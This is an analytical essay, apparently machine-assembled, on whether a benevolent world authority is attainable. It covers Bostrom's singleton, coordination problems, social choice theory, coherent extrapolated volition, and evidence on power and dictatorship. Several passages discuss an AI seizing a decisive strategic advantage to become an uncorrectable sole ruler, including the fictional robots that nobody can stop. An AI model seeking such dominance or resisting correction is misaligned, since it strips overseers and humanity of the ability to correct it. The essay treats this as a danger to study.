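# Whether a benevolent world authority is attainable, and the dangers of trying to build one

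## What a world authority would be and why people want one

A world authority is a single decision-making agency at the highest level of the world's political order, strong enough that nothing can displace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces proposals for something like it back to antiquity. They have usually presented it as a cure for war. Dante wanted a universal emperor, and in 1946 Albert Einstein wanted a world government with sole control of offensive weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines the idea more abstractly. It calls such an agency a "singleton" and gives it two powers. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations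 falls well short on both counts, because it has little power to compel the great powers and levies no taxes.

Almost any form of organisation can meet this definition. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship, or a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds capable humans at nearly all cognitive work) if no one else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom's oddest example is a moral code. Suppose the code requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people live by it, and can spot and penalise those who don't, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code spreads to everyone. If it is detailed enough to make world society pursue goals in a coordinated way, it counts as a singleton, even without a capital, army or head of state.

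A world authority could still contain a huge variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. A machine in that role might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life.

Because the idea is so broad, an argument for or against one kind of world authority may not apply to another. An objection to a conqueror's empire, for example, may not apply to a universal moral code. The serious controversy concerns versions with some kind of command centre (a state, a coalition, a machine), because someone could set out to build those. It also concerns the hope that the authority would be benevolent, meaning that it would reliably act for the good of everyone it governs and continue to do so. Bostrom doesn't include benevolence in the definition, and writes that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

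### The problems it would solve

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. The most common type is what political scientists call the collective action problem, in which several actors would all gain from fixing something, but each would rather leave the work to others. Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, traces much of the modern interest in world government to this problem.

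Climate change is the clearest example. In an invented case, a hundred equal countries can each spend $10 billion a year on cutting emissions, and each country's spending prevents $100 billion of damage, spread evenly over the world. A country acting alone pays $10 billion and gets back $1 billion. If all hundred act, each pays $10 billion and gets back $100 billion, but any one country could still come out $9 billion ahead by quitting, because it would save $10 billion and lose only $1 billion of the benefit. One government's good intentions don't change that incentive, but an authority could override it by collecting $10 billion from every country. Craig reports the advocates' careful claim that a world government wouldn't make such problems easy but is the only entity that can solve them. The word "only" is contestable, because treaties with penalties can also make quitting more expensive.

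Bostrom's own list has four items, which reach further into the future. The first is arms races, which could end in enormous destruction or extinction and which waste resources even when no war follows. The second is a race to colonise space. In the economist Robin Hanson's model of such a race, competing colonisers burn up the "cosmic commons", the unowned resources of the universe, unless a singleton prevents it.

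The third item is extreme inequality. A single state, elite group or individual might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources. But whoever did that might thereby become a singleton, which makes the proposed solution look much like the problem. Bostrom recognizes this and answers that an authority people had created before anyone gained such a lead could have shared the benefits more equally.

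Finally, he worries that evolution could favour traits that aren't worth having, because competition among people, firms or machines favours whatever spreads fastest. A world authority could change the conditions of competition so that better traits win.

The risk of nuclear war, which is one of the dangers of arms races, has drawn more people to world government than anything else. Deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening retaliation) may work for decades, but Craig argues that it has to work for as long as rival states hold nuclear weapons. In that time, a warning system could fail or a leader could panic. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, even though neither country's basic security was at stake. An authority able to stop states from acquiring nuclear arsenals would remove this danger.

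### How one might come about

Most advocates have preferred to create a world authority by consent. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe sign a perpetual alliance, let a permanent congress settle their disputes, and jointly fight any member that defied it. Rousseau, commenting on the scheme in 1756, found it perfectly rational but thought the princes would never agree to it. Einstein's later plan descended from Saint-Pierre's and called for a constitution that governments and nations would approve.

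Gradual integration requires states to give up less at any one time. The European Union is the usual model. Countries that had fought each other for centuries accepted common institutions that slowly reduced their sovereignty, without conquest. But member states still control their own defence, so the Union could not keep Britain out of the Iraq war, as Craig notes. The theorist Alexander Wendt sees unauthorised violence by great powers as the key problem with looser forms of global governance. In Bostrom's terms, integration has produced a fair amount of the power to control but very little of the power to prevent threats, which states are least willing to give up.

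Conquest could create a world authority without agreement between states. The American writer James Burnham thought a world state could arise only this way, and Craig recounts that Bertrand Russell once argued for war on the Soviet Union as the only means of getting a global government in time.

The remaining route is a technological lead. An agency that made a breakthrough in artificial intelligence, or in building machines molecule by molecule, could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. Writers on AI call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests, for example, that a country with superintelligence might outgrow the rest of the world economically, invent weapons no one can counter, or undermine its rivals' second-strike capability,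 which is their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The holder of such a lead would become a world authority only if it chose to use it.

All these routes lead from a multipolar world, where several actors can resist each other, to a unipolar one, where a single actor dominates all the rest. (International relations scholars use "unipolar" more loosely, for a world with one leading great power. They apply it to the period after the Cold War, though the United States of the 1990s was far from being a world authority.) Bostrom himself warned, in one sentence, that some ways of creating a singleton have downsides and risks of their own, especially if one nation or group tries to create it by force while its opponents still have significant powers. He added in brackets that trying to prevent a singleton can have downsides and risks too.

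### An old argument

The fear that a world authority would turn bad is much older than the technology. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He therefore feared that such a government would be both too strong and too weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kant's ideal was still a world republic of free and equal citizens, his nightmare was a universal despotism, and his goal in the meantime was a voluntary federation of free states.

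Craig offers two replies. The first is that war in Kant's day could not kill everyone, so the alternative to world government was less dangerous then than it is now. The second, which he takes from the political theorist Daniel Deudney, is that governments often justify repression by pointing to foreign enemies, which a world government would not have. The first reply is strong, but the second seems too quick, because a world authority by definition also has to prevent internal threats to its supremacy. A frightened ruler can use rebels, real or imagined, about as well as foreigners to justify repression.

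The atomic bomb briefly made world government a matter of practical politics. After 1945 Einstein, the University of Chicago's president Robert Hutchins and the columnist Dorothy Thompson campaigned for an immediate world state. As late as 1950 *Reader's Digest* was serialising a book in favour, and a United States Senate subcommittee was considering motions for world federalism. The movement faded quickly, after the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic weapons had failed and the Cold War had set in. Around 1960 Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, both realists about power, concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but neither could see how to create one.

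Political theorists have since returned to the subject. Wendt has called a world state inevitable, and Koenig-Archibugi argues in *The controversial case for a world government* that one may be more plausible and more desirable than its critics think. Work on existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, has also revived interest in the question. People who worry about such a catastrophe think a world authority might protect against the most dangerous technologies, but might also be a catastrophe itself.

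### Two separate objections

Researchers connected with the Foresight Institute, a technology organisation in California, have argued against a single ruler in this newer setting. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), say that a takeover by one AI would at best be a "Benevolent Dictator" scenario. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* distinguishes the danger of what rivals might do before a takeover from the danger of what the victor might want after it. These dangers lead to two arguments, which are easier to assess with their premises laid out.

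The benevolence objection concerns the authority once it exists:

1. A world authority that went wrong would be very hard to correct or remove, so it would have to be reliably benevolent.
2. Making it reliably benevolent would take an adequate account of what it should do for people who disagree, and also a way to keep power with rulers or machines that follow that account.
3. Nobody has such an account, or nobody can be confident of having one.
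4. No known arrangement keeps supreme power in good hands indefinitely.
5. So nobody can make a world authority reliably benevolent.

Either premise 3 or premise 4 is enough on its own. A perfect moral theory would not stop someone from later seizing power, and a machine that can't be corrupted is no better than one that can if its goals are wrong.

The transition objection concerns the attempt:

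1. Several actors today can start a ruinous war, and a credible bid for sole power threatens the independence of all of them, perhaps their survival.
2. The bidder faces a commitment problem: it cannot make a believable promise about what it will do once it is stronger.
3. Its rivals therefore have reason to attack while they still can, and the bidder, expecting this, has reason to attack before they do.
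4. A war of this kind could be an existential catastrophe.
5. Even without a war, the transition could remove chances to correct mistakes, and so leave fewer survivable futures, the courses of events still open in which humanity avoids existential catastrophe.
6. So the attempt could be disastrous even if the authority at the end of it would have been good.

Premise 3 combines two motives that strategists distinguish. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if the rival has no plan to attack anyone. A pre-emptive attack responds to a belief that the rival is about to strike. The bid for sole power gives other states a preventive motive, and their preparations then give the bidder a pre-emptive one. If each side gains by going first, fear alone can start the war, a condition called first-strike instability. Writers on AI don't always observe the distinction.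 TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* uses "preemptive sabotage" for action against a state that attempts to seize AI supremacy, which is strictly preventive. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) uses the stricter term. The difference matters because a state can start a preventive war on a forecast alone, without any sign of hostile intent.

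The two objections are independent. If the builders had the right account of what an authority should do, and a design that would never decay, they would have answered the benevolence objection. But a rival government would still see a foreign power about to become unstoppable, with only that power's word for what would come next, so every premise of the transition objection would still hold. If instead all states joined freely and peacefully by treaty, the fear of attack would mostly disappear, but the benevolence objection would be as strong as before.

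Rivals would have less reason to attack a project if they could verify that it was benevolent, so a real solution to the problem of benevolence, with proof that outsiders accepted, would also weaken premise 2 of the transition objection. But rivals act on what they believe about the project, and they could wrongly trust it or wrongly fear it. The Foresight Institute chapter argues that if states merely believed a world-dominating AI was possible, they would have an incentive to attack even if nobody could ever build one.

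Neither argument is enough on its own to decide what anyone should do. A world of separate nuclear powers runs some risk of extinction each year, and several more centuries of that risk might be worse than a moderately good authority or a moderately dangerous transition.

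## Why there is no agreed account of what a benevolent ruler should do

The benevolence objection rests partly on the claim that nobody has an adequate account of what a world authority should do for people who disagree. The philosopher Karl Popper thought the search for a perfect ruler begins with the wrong question, an argument he made in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and restated in *From the archives* (Popper, 1988). He complained that political theorists since Plato had asked "Who should rule?" Plato's answer was the best people, the medieval answer was God acting through his representatives, and Marx thought the choice lay between workers and capitalists. Popper wanted to ask instead how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. He proposed a constitution that lets a majority vote dismiss the government. He thought this was the best procedure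 anyone had invented so far, though he didn't think majorities were usually right. He added that even a benevolent dictator would rob everyone else of their responsibility.

Peterson and colleagues use Popper's question to criticize plans for a benevolent superintelligence. They argue that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky want to construct a perfect dictator rather than find one, and so face many of the old problems. Such plans make humanity's safety depend on answering questions that philosophers have disputed for thousands of years, and these questions will probably still be unanswered when the technology is built.

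Popper's question doesn't replace the old one, because a government that voters can dismiss still has to decide what to do until they dismiss it. But the power to dismiss it limits the harm its mistakes can do. A world authority could have this advantage if it were a democratic republic that replaced its officials every few years, though they might refuse to leave. A machine with fixed goals would not have it, so its builders would have to get the goals right at the start. An obvious approach is to ask people what they want and add up the answers.

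### Adding up what people want

Suppose a world authority can afford only one enormous project. Option A would end extreme poverty, B would stop climate change, and C would cure the diseases of old age. Humanity is divided into three equal blocs. Bloc 1 ranks A over B over C, bloc 2 ranks B over C over A, and bloc 3 ranks C over A over B.

If the authority holds a vote on each pair, A beats B with the support of blocs 1 and 3, B beats C with the support of blocs 1 and 2, and C beats A with the support of blocs 2 and 3. The majority's preferences go round in a circle, a possibility that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. Whichever project the authority picks, two thirds of humanity would prefer one particular alternative. Whoever sets the order of voting can also choose the winner, because the project left out of the first vote always beats the winner of that vote. If A faces B first,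 for example, A wins and then loses to C.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he asked which rules could turn everyone's individual rankings into one ranking for society, and set five conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for any rankings that people might turn out to have.
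- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, society's ranking agrees.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single person whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever everyone else prefers.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

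With more than two options, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all five conditions, which include working for every possible combination of rankings. The theorem doesn't imply that real preferences always form cycles, or that an authority can never make a reasonable choice.

Relaxing any one of the conditions makes it possible to satisfy the rest, usually with some drawback. For example, majority voting among an odd number of people never produces a cycle if all the options lie along a single line, such as how high to set a tax, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Disagreements about religion, liberty and the value of wild nature rarely fit this pattern.

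Another way out is to give up independence. The Borda count gives an option four points for a first place out of four, three for a second, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. But if the first voter pretends to like B least, B drops to 9 and A wins. Borda is said to have replied that he meant his scheme for honest people, but voters would have a strong motive to lie if the result decided policy for the whole world.

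Weakening the demand for an ordering does not solve the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if ties in society's ranking need not be consistent with one another, the only additional rules this allows give power to a group whose members decide when they all agree and can each veto a decision. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council already have a similar arrangement, and few people consider it a good example of benevolent rule.

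Grades are more promising. If people mark each option from "terrible" to "excellent", and society ranks the options by their middle grade, the result satisfies Arrow's conditions, reworded for grades. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his framework had left this possibility out. But people have to mean roughly the same thing by "excellent". If their standards can differ without limit, a closely related impossibility result applies.

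### Comparing gains and losses

Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to include this information and found that the theorem still applies unless the strength of preferences can be compared from one person to another.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi assumed that each person, and an observer judging for society, follows the standard rules for rational choice under risk. He also assumed that the observer is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone else is. He proved that the observer must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities, but his proof doesn't determine the weights.

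Here are invented figures for how well each bloc would do under each project. They agree with the rankings that produced the cycle.

| Project | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 | Total | Worst-off bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: end extreme poverty | 10 | 1 | 7 | 18 | 1 |
| B: stop climate change | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| C: cure diseases of old age | 1 | 3 | 9 | 13 | 1 |

The cycle is gone, but two options can now be defended as the winner. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total, picks A. Someone who gives priority to the worst off, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, picks B. The figures are also open to dispute. If the members of bloc 2 feel everything twice as strongly as the table assumes, their column becomes 2, 12 and 6, and B has the highest total, by 22 to 19.

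Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. That seems too sceptical, because people can see without a theory that a starving man gains more from a meal than a rich man does. An authority could do a lot of good with comparisons as rough as that. Rough comparisons fail when the stakes are harder to put on one scale, for example when one group's sacred mountain is another group's only source of lithium. So Arrow's theorem is a weaker obstacle to benevolence than it is often thought to be. Disagreement about which comparisons to make, and which moral theory to apply to them, is harder to resolve.

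### Many values, and doubt about which are right

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought some of this disagreement could never end. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) he argued that people have many genuine ultimate aims, that these aims sometimes conflict, and that no common measure settles every conflict. This view, called value pluralism, still allows that some things, such as cruelty, are simply wrong. A pluralist can also think that liberty and equality are both good, that more of one sometimes means less of the other, and that reasonable societies may balance them differently. If that is right, an authority that imposes one balance everywhere makes a mistake even if that balance is reasonable, because it suppresses other good ways to live.

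Moral uncertainty is a separate problem, which arises even if exactly one moral theory is correct, because nobody can be sure which one it is. Suppose an authority must choose between a future with ten billion people living excellent lives and one with a hundred billion living modest lives. It is 60% confident in a theory that favours the higher average and 40% confident in one that favours the larger total. If it follows the likelier theory, it accepts, by its own estimate, a 40% chance of an enormous error. It could try to weigh how much is at stake according to each theory, but the theories have no common unit, so comparing stakes across theories raises the same problem as comparing welfare across people.

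Bostrom has suggested treating moral theories as parties in a parliament. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the AI-alignment reference site Arbital, a theory could have more influence on the decisions that matter most to it in exchange for less influence on others. This is a sensible approach for an uncertain ruler, but someone still has to decide which theories get seats and how many seats each one gets.

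A ruler with good motives would still face both difficulties. In the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, which Yudkowsky uses as a warning, robots protect human life and prevent pain but care nothing for liberty or anything else that people love. The robots aren't corrupt, but they pursue only one of many good aims, and nobody can make them stop.

### What people would want if they knew more

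Yudkowsky (2004) tried to avoid writing any particular moral theory into the machine. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he proposed that a superintelligence act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wished to be, and had matured together. It would act where these improved wishes agree.

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but in an obvious sense he wants box B. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve. Fred claims that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred outgrew the hatred, he would be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The machine only has to correct a factual mistake in the first case,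 but in the second it has to predict what sort of person Fred would become and treat that person as the authority on what Fred wants.

To do this for everyone, the machine would need at least an approximate model of each living person's mind. It would have to work out how each person would change after learning new facts and hearing new arguments, and also how they would change one another. Yudkowsky concedes that social interaction is probably intractable to predict in the real world. His machine would therefore estimate how far to trust its own results. It would measure how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is ("spread"), how far it contradicts itself ("muddle"), and how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now ("distance"). A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, and it would take less agreement to prevent something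 than to bring it about. If the results were too chaotic, the machine should stop safely rather than guess. (By the end of the paper he had demoted the weighting rules to optional extras.)

The proposal has its attractions. In Arbital's example, the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence and give it their own values, such as glorious death in battle. That would have been a calamity for everyone since. They would have done better to ask it what they would value after learning more. People who disagree about morality might also accept the procedure in advance, much as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on an experiment to measure it.

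But an experiment works because the electron has one mass for both scientists to find, whereas people's extrapolated wishes may not converge. More knowledge can settle a disagreement that rests on a factual mistake. But if one woman puts loyalty to her family above impartial kindness, her neighbour does the reverse, and neither is wrong about the facts, longer reflection might just make each of them more consistent. Their final views might also depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, which the machine has to choose. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists convergence and coherence among the proposal's strong assumptions.

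Arbital's reply is that the machine should leave alone whatever people don't agree about. Nearly everyone would object to being converted into paperclips, so the machine should prevent that, but it shouldn't interfere with people's choice of pizza toppings. This rule works well for these two cases, but most serious political questions fall somewhere between them. If people's extrapolated wishes didn't agree on anything, Arbital would treat this as a fault in the designers' definition and have them rethink it. It also warns against trying a dozen definitions, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

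Where people do disagree and the machine has to act, it needs some way to weigh their wishes, and idealising those wishes doesn't remove the problems of voting. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* discusses an AI that consults the extrapolated wishes of billions of people and always picks an option that beats every other in a one-on-one vote, if there is one. No such option exists when majority preferences form a cycle. If 51% of people share a first choice, that option wins, however badly the other 49% would suffer from it. Weighting by strength of feeling would protect the minority, but it requires comparing how strongly different people feel, and somebody would have to defend those comparisons.

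Bargaining has its own dangers. In one version of Bostrom's parliament, if the talks fail, a randomly chosen party becomes dictator, with each party's chance proportional to its size. Thomas Cederborg objects to this. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the others, the expected value of failed talks would be 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to concede practically everything to the 1%. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out random dictatorship as a starting point, and adds that his own proposal probably wasn't a good thing for unenhanced humans to attempt anyway.

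Humanity's extrapolated wishes might also agree on something terrible. Arbital considers a world where 90% of people, even after ideal reflection, would happily keep artificial people as slaves. As a safeguard, it suggests extrapolating the wishes of the project's contributors and letting them veto the result. That might prevent an atrocity, but it would also give the contributors a power nobody else has, which the original scheme was meant to avoid.

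There is also no agreement on whom to count. Arbital counts every living human, on the grounds that this line is simple to draw and includes everyone now in the political process. A commenter on the page lists other schemes, which would weight people by their current influence or include everyone who has ever lived, future generations, or all creatures with wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky hoped that a reasonable starting definition would improve itself, and that different starting definitions might all lead to the same result. He also allowed that they might lead to different results, in which case the programmers' first choice would shape everything afterwards.

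### What a ruler would have to know

Even if everyone agreed on a ruler's aims, the ruler would still have to know how to achieve them. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner has the relevant knowledge, because it is scattered among millions of people. He used the example of tin. Suppose a mine floods and the world has 10,000 tonnes less tin this year. One cannery could switch to aluminium cheaply. An electronics factory has no substitute for tin solder but could waste less of it. To cut the least valuable uses, a planner would have to find this out for every firm that uses tin.

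When the price rises, the cannery switches and the factory changes its process without a planner, and neither manager needs to know about the flood. Some of the knowledge doesn't exist until the price rises, because the factory manager had no reason to look for waste before.

The traditional reply to Hayek is that better computers could solve the problem. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, the socialist economist Oskar Lange claimed that a computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second. Advanced AI strengthens this reply because it could also collect much of the data, by tracking stocks and shipments and estimating what each factory could do without. If Hayek's problem were only one of collecting and processing information, a superintelligence might well solve it.

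Part of the problem would remain, because a manager who expects the planner to ration tin by need has a reason to exaggerate how much he needs, just as the voter had a reason to pretend to dislike B. The economy would also grow more complicated as its members acquired AI of their own. The Foresight Institute chapter predicts that larger markets will bring more specialised knowledge and more varied goals. It warns against the "fatal conceit" (a phrase Hayek used as a book title) that anyone could design in detail an intelligent system that works better than a framework for cooperation.

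It is hard to predict how far the central ruler would lag behind, since both sides would improve together. In any case, Hayek's argument is about detailed management, and a world authority could let markets allocate goods such as tin. Prices don't settle the moral question either, because they reflect people's wants in proportion to their money. A rich person who wants something on a whim can outbid a poor person who needs it for medicine.

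### An authority with only a few rules

The best answer to all these difficulties may be an authority that does very little. It might ban weapons of mass destruction and wars of conquest, prevent anyone from overthrowing the arrangement, and leave everything else to its members. Yudkowsky liked the idea of a small set of background rules that anyone could learn, though he wanted humanity's extrapolated volition to choose them.

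Such an authority wouldn't have to choose between poverty, climate and disease, so Condorcet's cycle would matter little. It wouldn't need a complete ranking of possible futures, which is what Arrow's theorem concerns. It could let different societies balance liberty and equality differently, as Berlin would wish, and it wouldn't have to ration tin. Above all, people with very different values could support a ban on engineered plagues, each for their own reasons. The objection that nobody knows what a benevolent authority should do is therefore much weaker against this design than against one that tries to make everyone's life go well.

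Even a minimal authority faces some conflict between values. Sen showed that a rule that must handle any set of preferences cannot always both respect everyone's private sphere and give people what they unanimously prefer. In his example, there is one copy of a scandalous novel. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have a libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each controls his own reading, the prude declines the book and the libertine reads it, yet both would prefer that the prude had read it. A defender of minimal authority can reply that it is meant to protect private choices, not to satisfy every shared preference. This position is consistent, but it gives liberty priority over unanimous preferences.

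Leaving matters to the members is not neutral either. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic judgment vs sophists economists and calculators* points out that social choices happen even when they result from disorganised processes rather than deliberation. An authority that could stop child labour but doesn't has let local employers decide. The members also start with unequal property, and a rule of voluntary exchange protects people poorly if they have nothing that others want to buy. Peterson and colleagues, who favour voluntary cooperation, recognise that human skills may have little economic value once machines surpass them, and suggest distributing tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. Someone would then have to decide who gets those rights and in what shares, which is the kind of question a minimal authority was supposed to avoid.

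Some of the deepest moral disputes concern what the rules should cover. Even a modest-sounding rule like "prevent serious harm" requires someone to decide whether it applies to animals, fetuses, artificial minds, or children whose parents want to raise them in isolation. Emergencies call for exceptions, so someone must also decide what counts as an emergency. Mistakes at this stage may be hard to undo. Yudkowsky left even the background rules he favoured out of the machine's initial design, partly because such rules are harder to remove once built in than to add later.

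Enforcing even a few rules can require a lot of power. Hardly any rule is less controversial than a ban on biological weapons, but a small laboratory can break it, and Peterson and colleagues compare the monitoring needed to enforce it with that of a pervasive surveillance state. They would prefer an automatic, decentralised network that reveals nothing to any human unless it detects activity that meets criteria agreed in advance. Criteria broad enough to catch every dangerous experiment would also expose a lot of innocent research, but narrowing them to protect researchers' privacy would sometimes let a weapon go undetected. Someone has to choose the criteria, and people who all support the ban could disagree bitterly about them.

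## Why power would be hard to keep in good hands

Even if philosophers agreed on what a world authority should do, some person or body would still have to hold its power. Everyone else would need some reason to believe that this holder and its successors would do what had been agreed.

### Choosing the ruler

Even with a good test of character, selectors could easily choose the wrong ruler if few candidates are benevolent. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates to run the world authority are benevolent. The selectors have a test, better than most employers have, that passes 95% of the benevolent candidates and only 20% of the others. Then 95 benevolent candidates pass, but so do 180 of the other 900. If the selectors choose at random from these 275, the chance of a benevolent ruler is 95/275, or about 35%.

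A real contest for power would probably produce a benevolent winner less often than a random draw, because candidates who are willing to lie, bribe and threaten have an advantage over those who aren't. If each of the other 180 candidates is three times as likely to win as each of the 95 benevolent ones, the chance of a benevolent winner falls to 95/(95 + 3 × 180), or about 15%.

These results depend heavily on the proportion of candidates who are benevolent. If half were, the chances would be about 83% and 61%. Nobody knows the true proportion, though "benevolent" here means reliably good when no one can object, which is a much higher standard than being a decent neighbour. A better test would also help, but it would have to be very accurate. With 10% benevolent candidates and a contest that favours non-benevolent candidates three to one, selectors who wanted to be 95% sure of a benevolent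 winner could let through only about one in 540 of the others. A second test may not help much, since a candidate who charmed one panel will probably charm the next.

Democracies use worse tests than this to choose leaders and mostly manage, because voters can dismiss the bad ones, as Popper wanted. Selection is a much more serious problem for an office whose holder nobody can remove.

### What power does to people

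A test given before someone takes office also can't measure how the office will change them. Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt. Many rulers have been corrupt, but that doesn't prove him right, because corrupt people may be keener to get power. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by giving power to people who did nothing to win it.

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments in which leaders had complete freedom to decide their whole group's payouts in real money. Leaders could pay themselves more, but every 5 units they gained cost their followers 6, so taking more left the group poorer overall. The researchers varied a leader's power by changing the number of followers and the number of options open to the leader. In the first study, with 478 participants, both kinds of power independently predicted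 how corruptly leaders behaved.

A second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. The participants had endorsed a norm for how a responsible leader should divide the money, and the researchers reminded the leaders of it. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone at the start. Leaders who scored well on a personality measure of honesty made fewer antisocial decisions at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This weakens the case for relying on selection, because honesty is the trait a selection test would try to measure.

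The researchers explain this with a simple model. A leader gains money from each extra unit taken, but feels guilt about each unit beyond what the norm allows. The model assumes that this guilt shrinks as power grows. Suppose, using invented figures, that each unit is worth 5 to the leader and the guilt subtracts 6. The leader stops at the norm. If power reduces the guilt to 4, each further unit brings a net gain of 1, and the leader takes as much as possible. A modest drop in guilt can therefore greatly increase how much the leader takes.

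The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes another experiment, in which researchers told 206 people that they had achieved the best leadership score, but told only half of them that they would be the "boss" of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards. The researchers attributed the results to power inflating people's narcissism.

These games were very different from ruling the world. The stakes and the groups were small, and the leaders knew that scientists were recording their choices. But in the first set of experiments, no follower could overrule the leader, and in that respect they resemble a world authority more than most politics does. They are decent evidence that unchecked power makes some ordinary people behave worse, but they can't show how much worse a person would become after twenty years of it, or whether a rare individual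 might resist.

### What autocrats do to economies

Any large group of rulers will include some who presided over a boom by luck, so individual successes are weak evidence for benevolent dictatorship. Its admirers usually cite such successes, especially that of Lee Kuan Yew, whom many people credit with Singapore's prosperity.

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) tried to isolate the effect of leaders on national growth by studying those who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths is more or less random, so changes in growth are unlikely to have caused them. Growth changed with the leader, and autocrats accounted for the effect. But the method only shows whether leaders matter. It doesn't show whether they do good or harm.

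In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, Rizio and Skali (2020) used data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 to count the autocrats whose countries grew unusually fast and those whose countries grew unusually slowly, then compared each count with what chance alone would produce. Autocrats with unusually fast growth were about as common as chance would predict, while those with unusually slow growth were significantly more common than chance would predict.

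They then compared growth before each autocrat took power with growth in the five or ten years after. Growth was no different after a "good" autocrat took over, so these rulers seem mostly to have inherited their success. It was significantly lower after a "bad" one did. One of their examples is Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire from 1965 to 1997. Average income fell by at least half while he collected a fortune of around $5 billion. He also jailed officials at will, often for corruption.

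Rizio and Skali acknowledge contrary earlier work by William Easterly and Steven Pennings, who concluded that national leaders in general matter little for growth. Dictatorships also differ in how they affect growth. The research described in UChicago Harris' *Personalist Penalty* covers 179 countries between 1960 and 2010 and compares autocracies with one another. It found that where autocracy reduces growth, the damage is concentrated in personalist regimes, in which one individual dominates. Autocracies with structured parties, legislatures or military constraints grew at rates statistically indistinguishable from democracies. The lack of anyone who can restrain the ruler may therefore do more damage than the lack of elections.

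For a world authority, this evidence could be either too gloomy or too cheerful. It may be too gloomy because many dictators plunder in a hurry, fearing that they won't last. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a bandit who settles down and expects to go on taxing the same people has a reason to let them prosper. No ruler would be more settled than a world authority. (Olson's argument protects people only as long as the ruler profits from their work, which might not be the case once machines do most of it.)

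These figures may be too optimistic because every country in the data had neighbours. Bostrom notes that when a single state stagnates, other states overtake it, some of its people leave, foreign technology trickles in, and more successful societies give reformers a model. Rivals may even invade. None of this would help people living under a bad world authority. Growth is also only a small part of benevolence. A ruler who doubled incomes while murdering a minority would count as a success in these figures.

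### Promises that nobody can enforce

If restraint matters more than character, the obvious remedy is a constitution, but a ruler with nobody above them has to be trusted to obey it.

Ronald Coase's theorem holds, roughly, that people who can bargain freely and at no cost will find an arrangement that wastes nothing, whoever starts out with the rights. Applied to politics, the theorem makes bad government seem puzzling. If a dictator steals $5 billion a year and does $20 billion of damage to his citizens in the process, they could offer him $8 billion a year to govern honestly. He would be $3 billion better off and they would be $12 billion better off.

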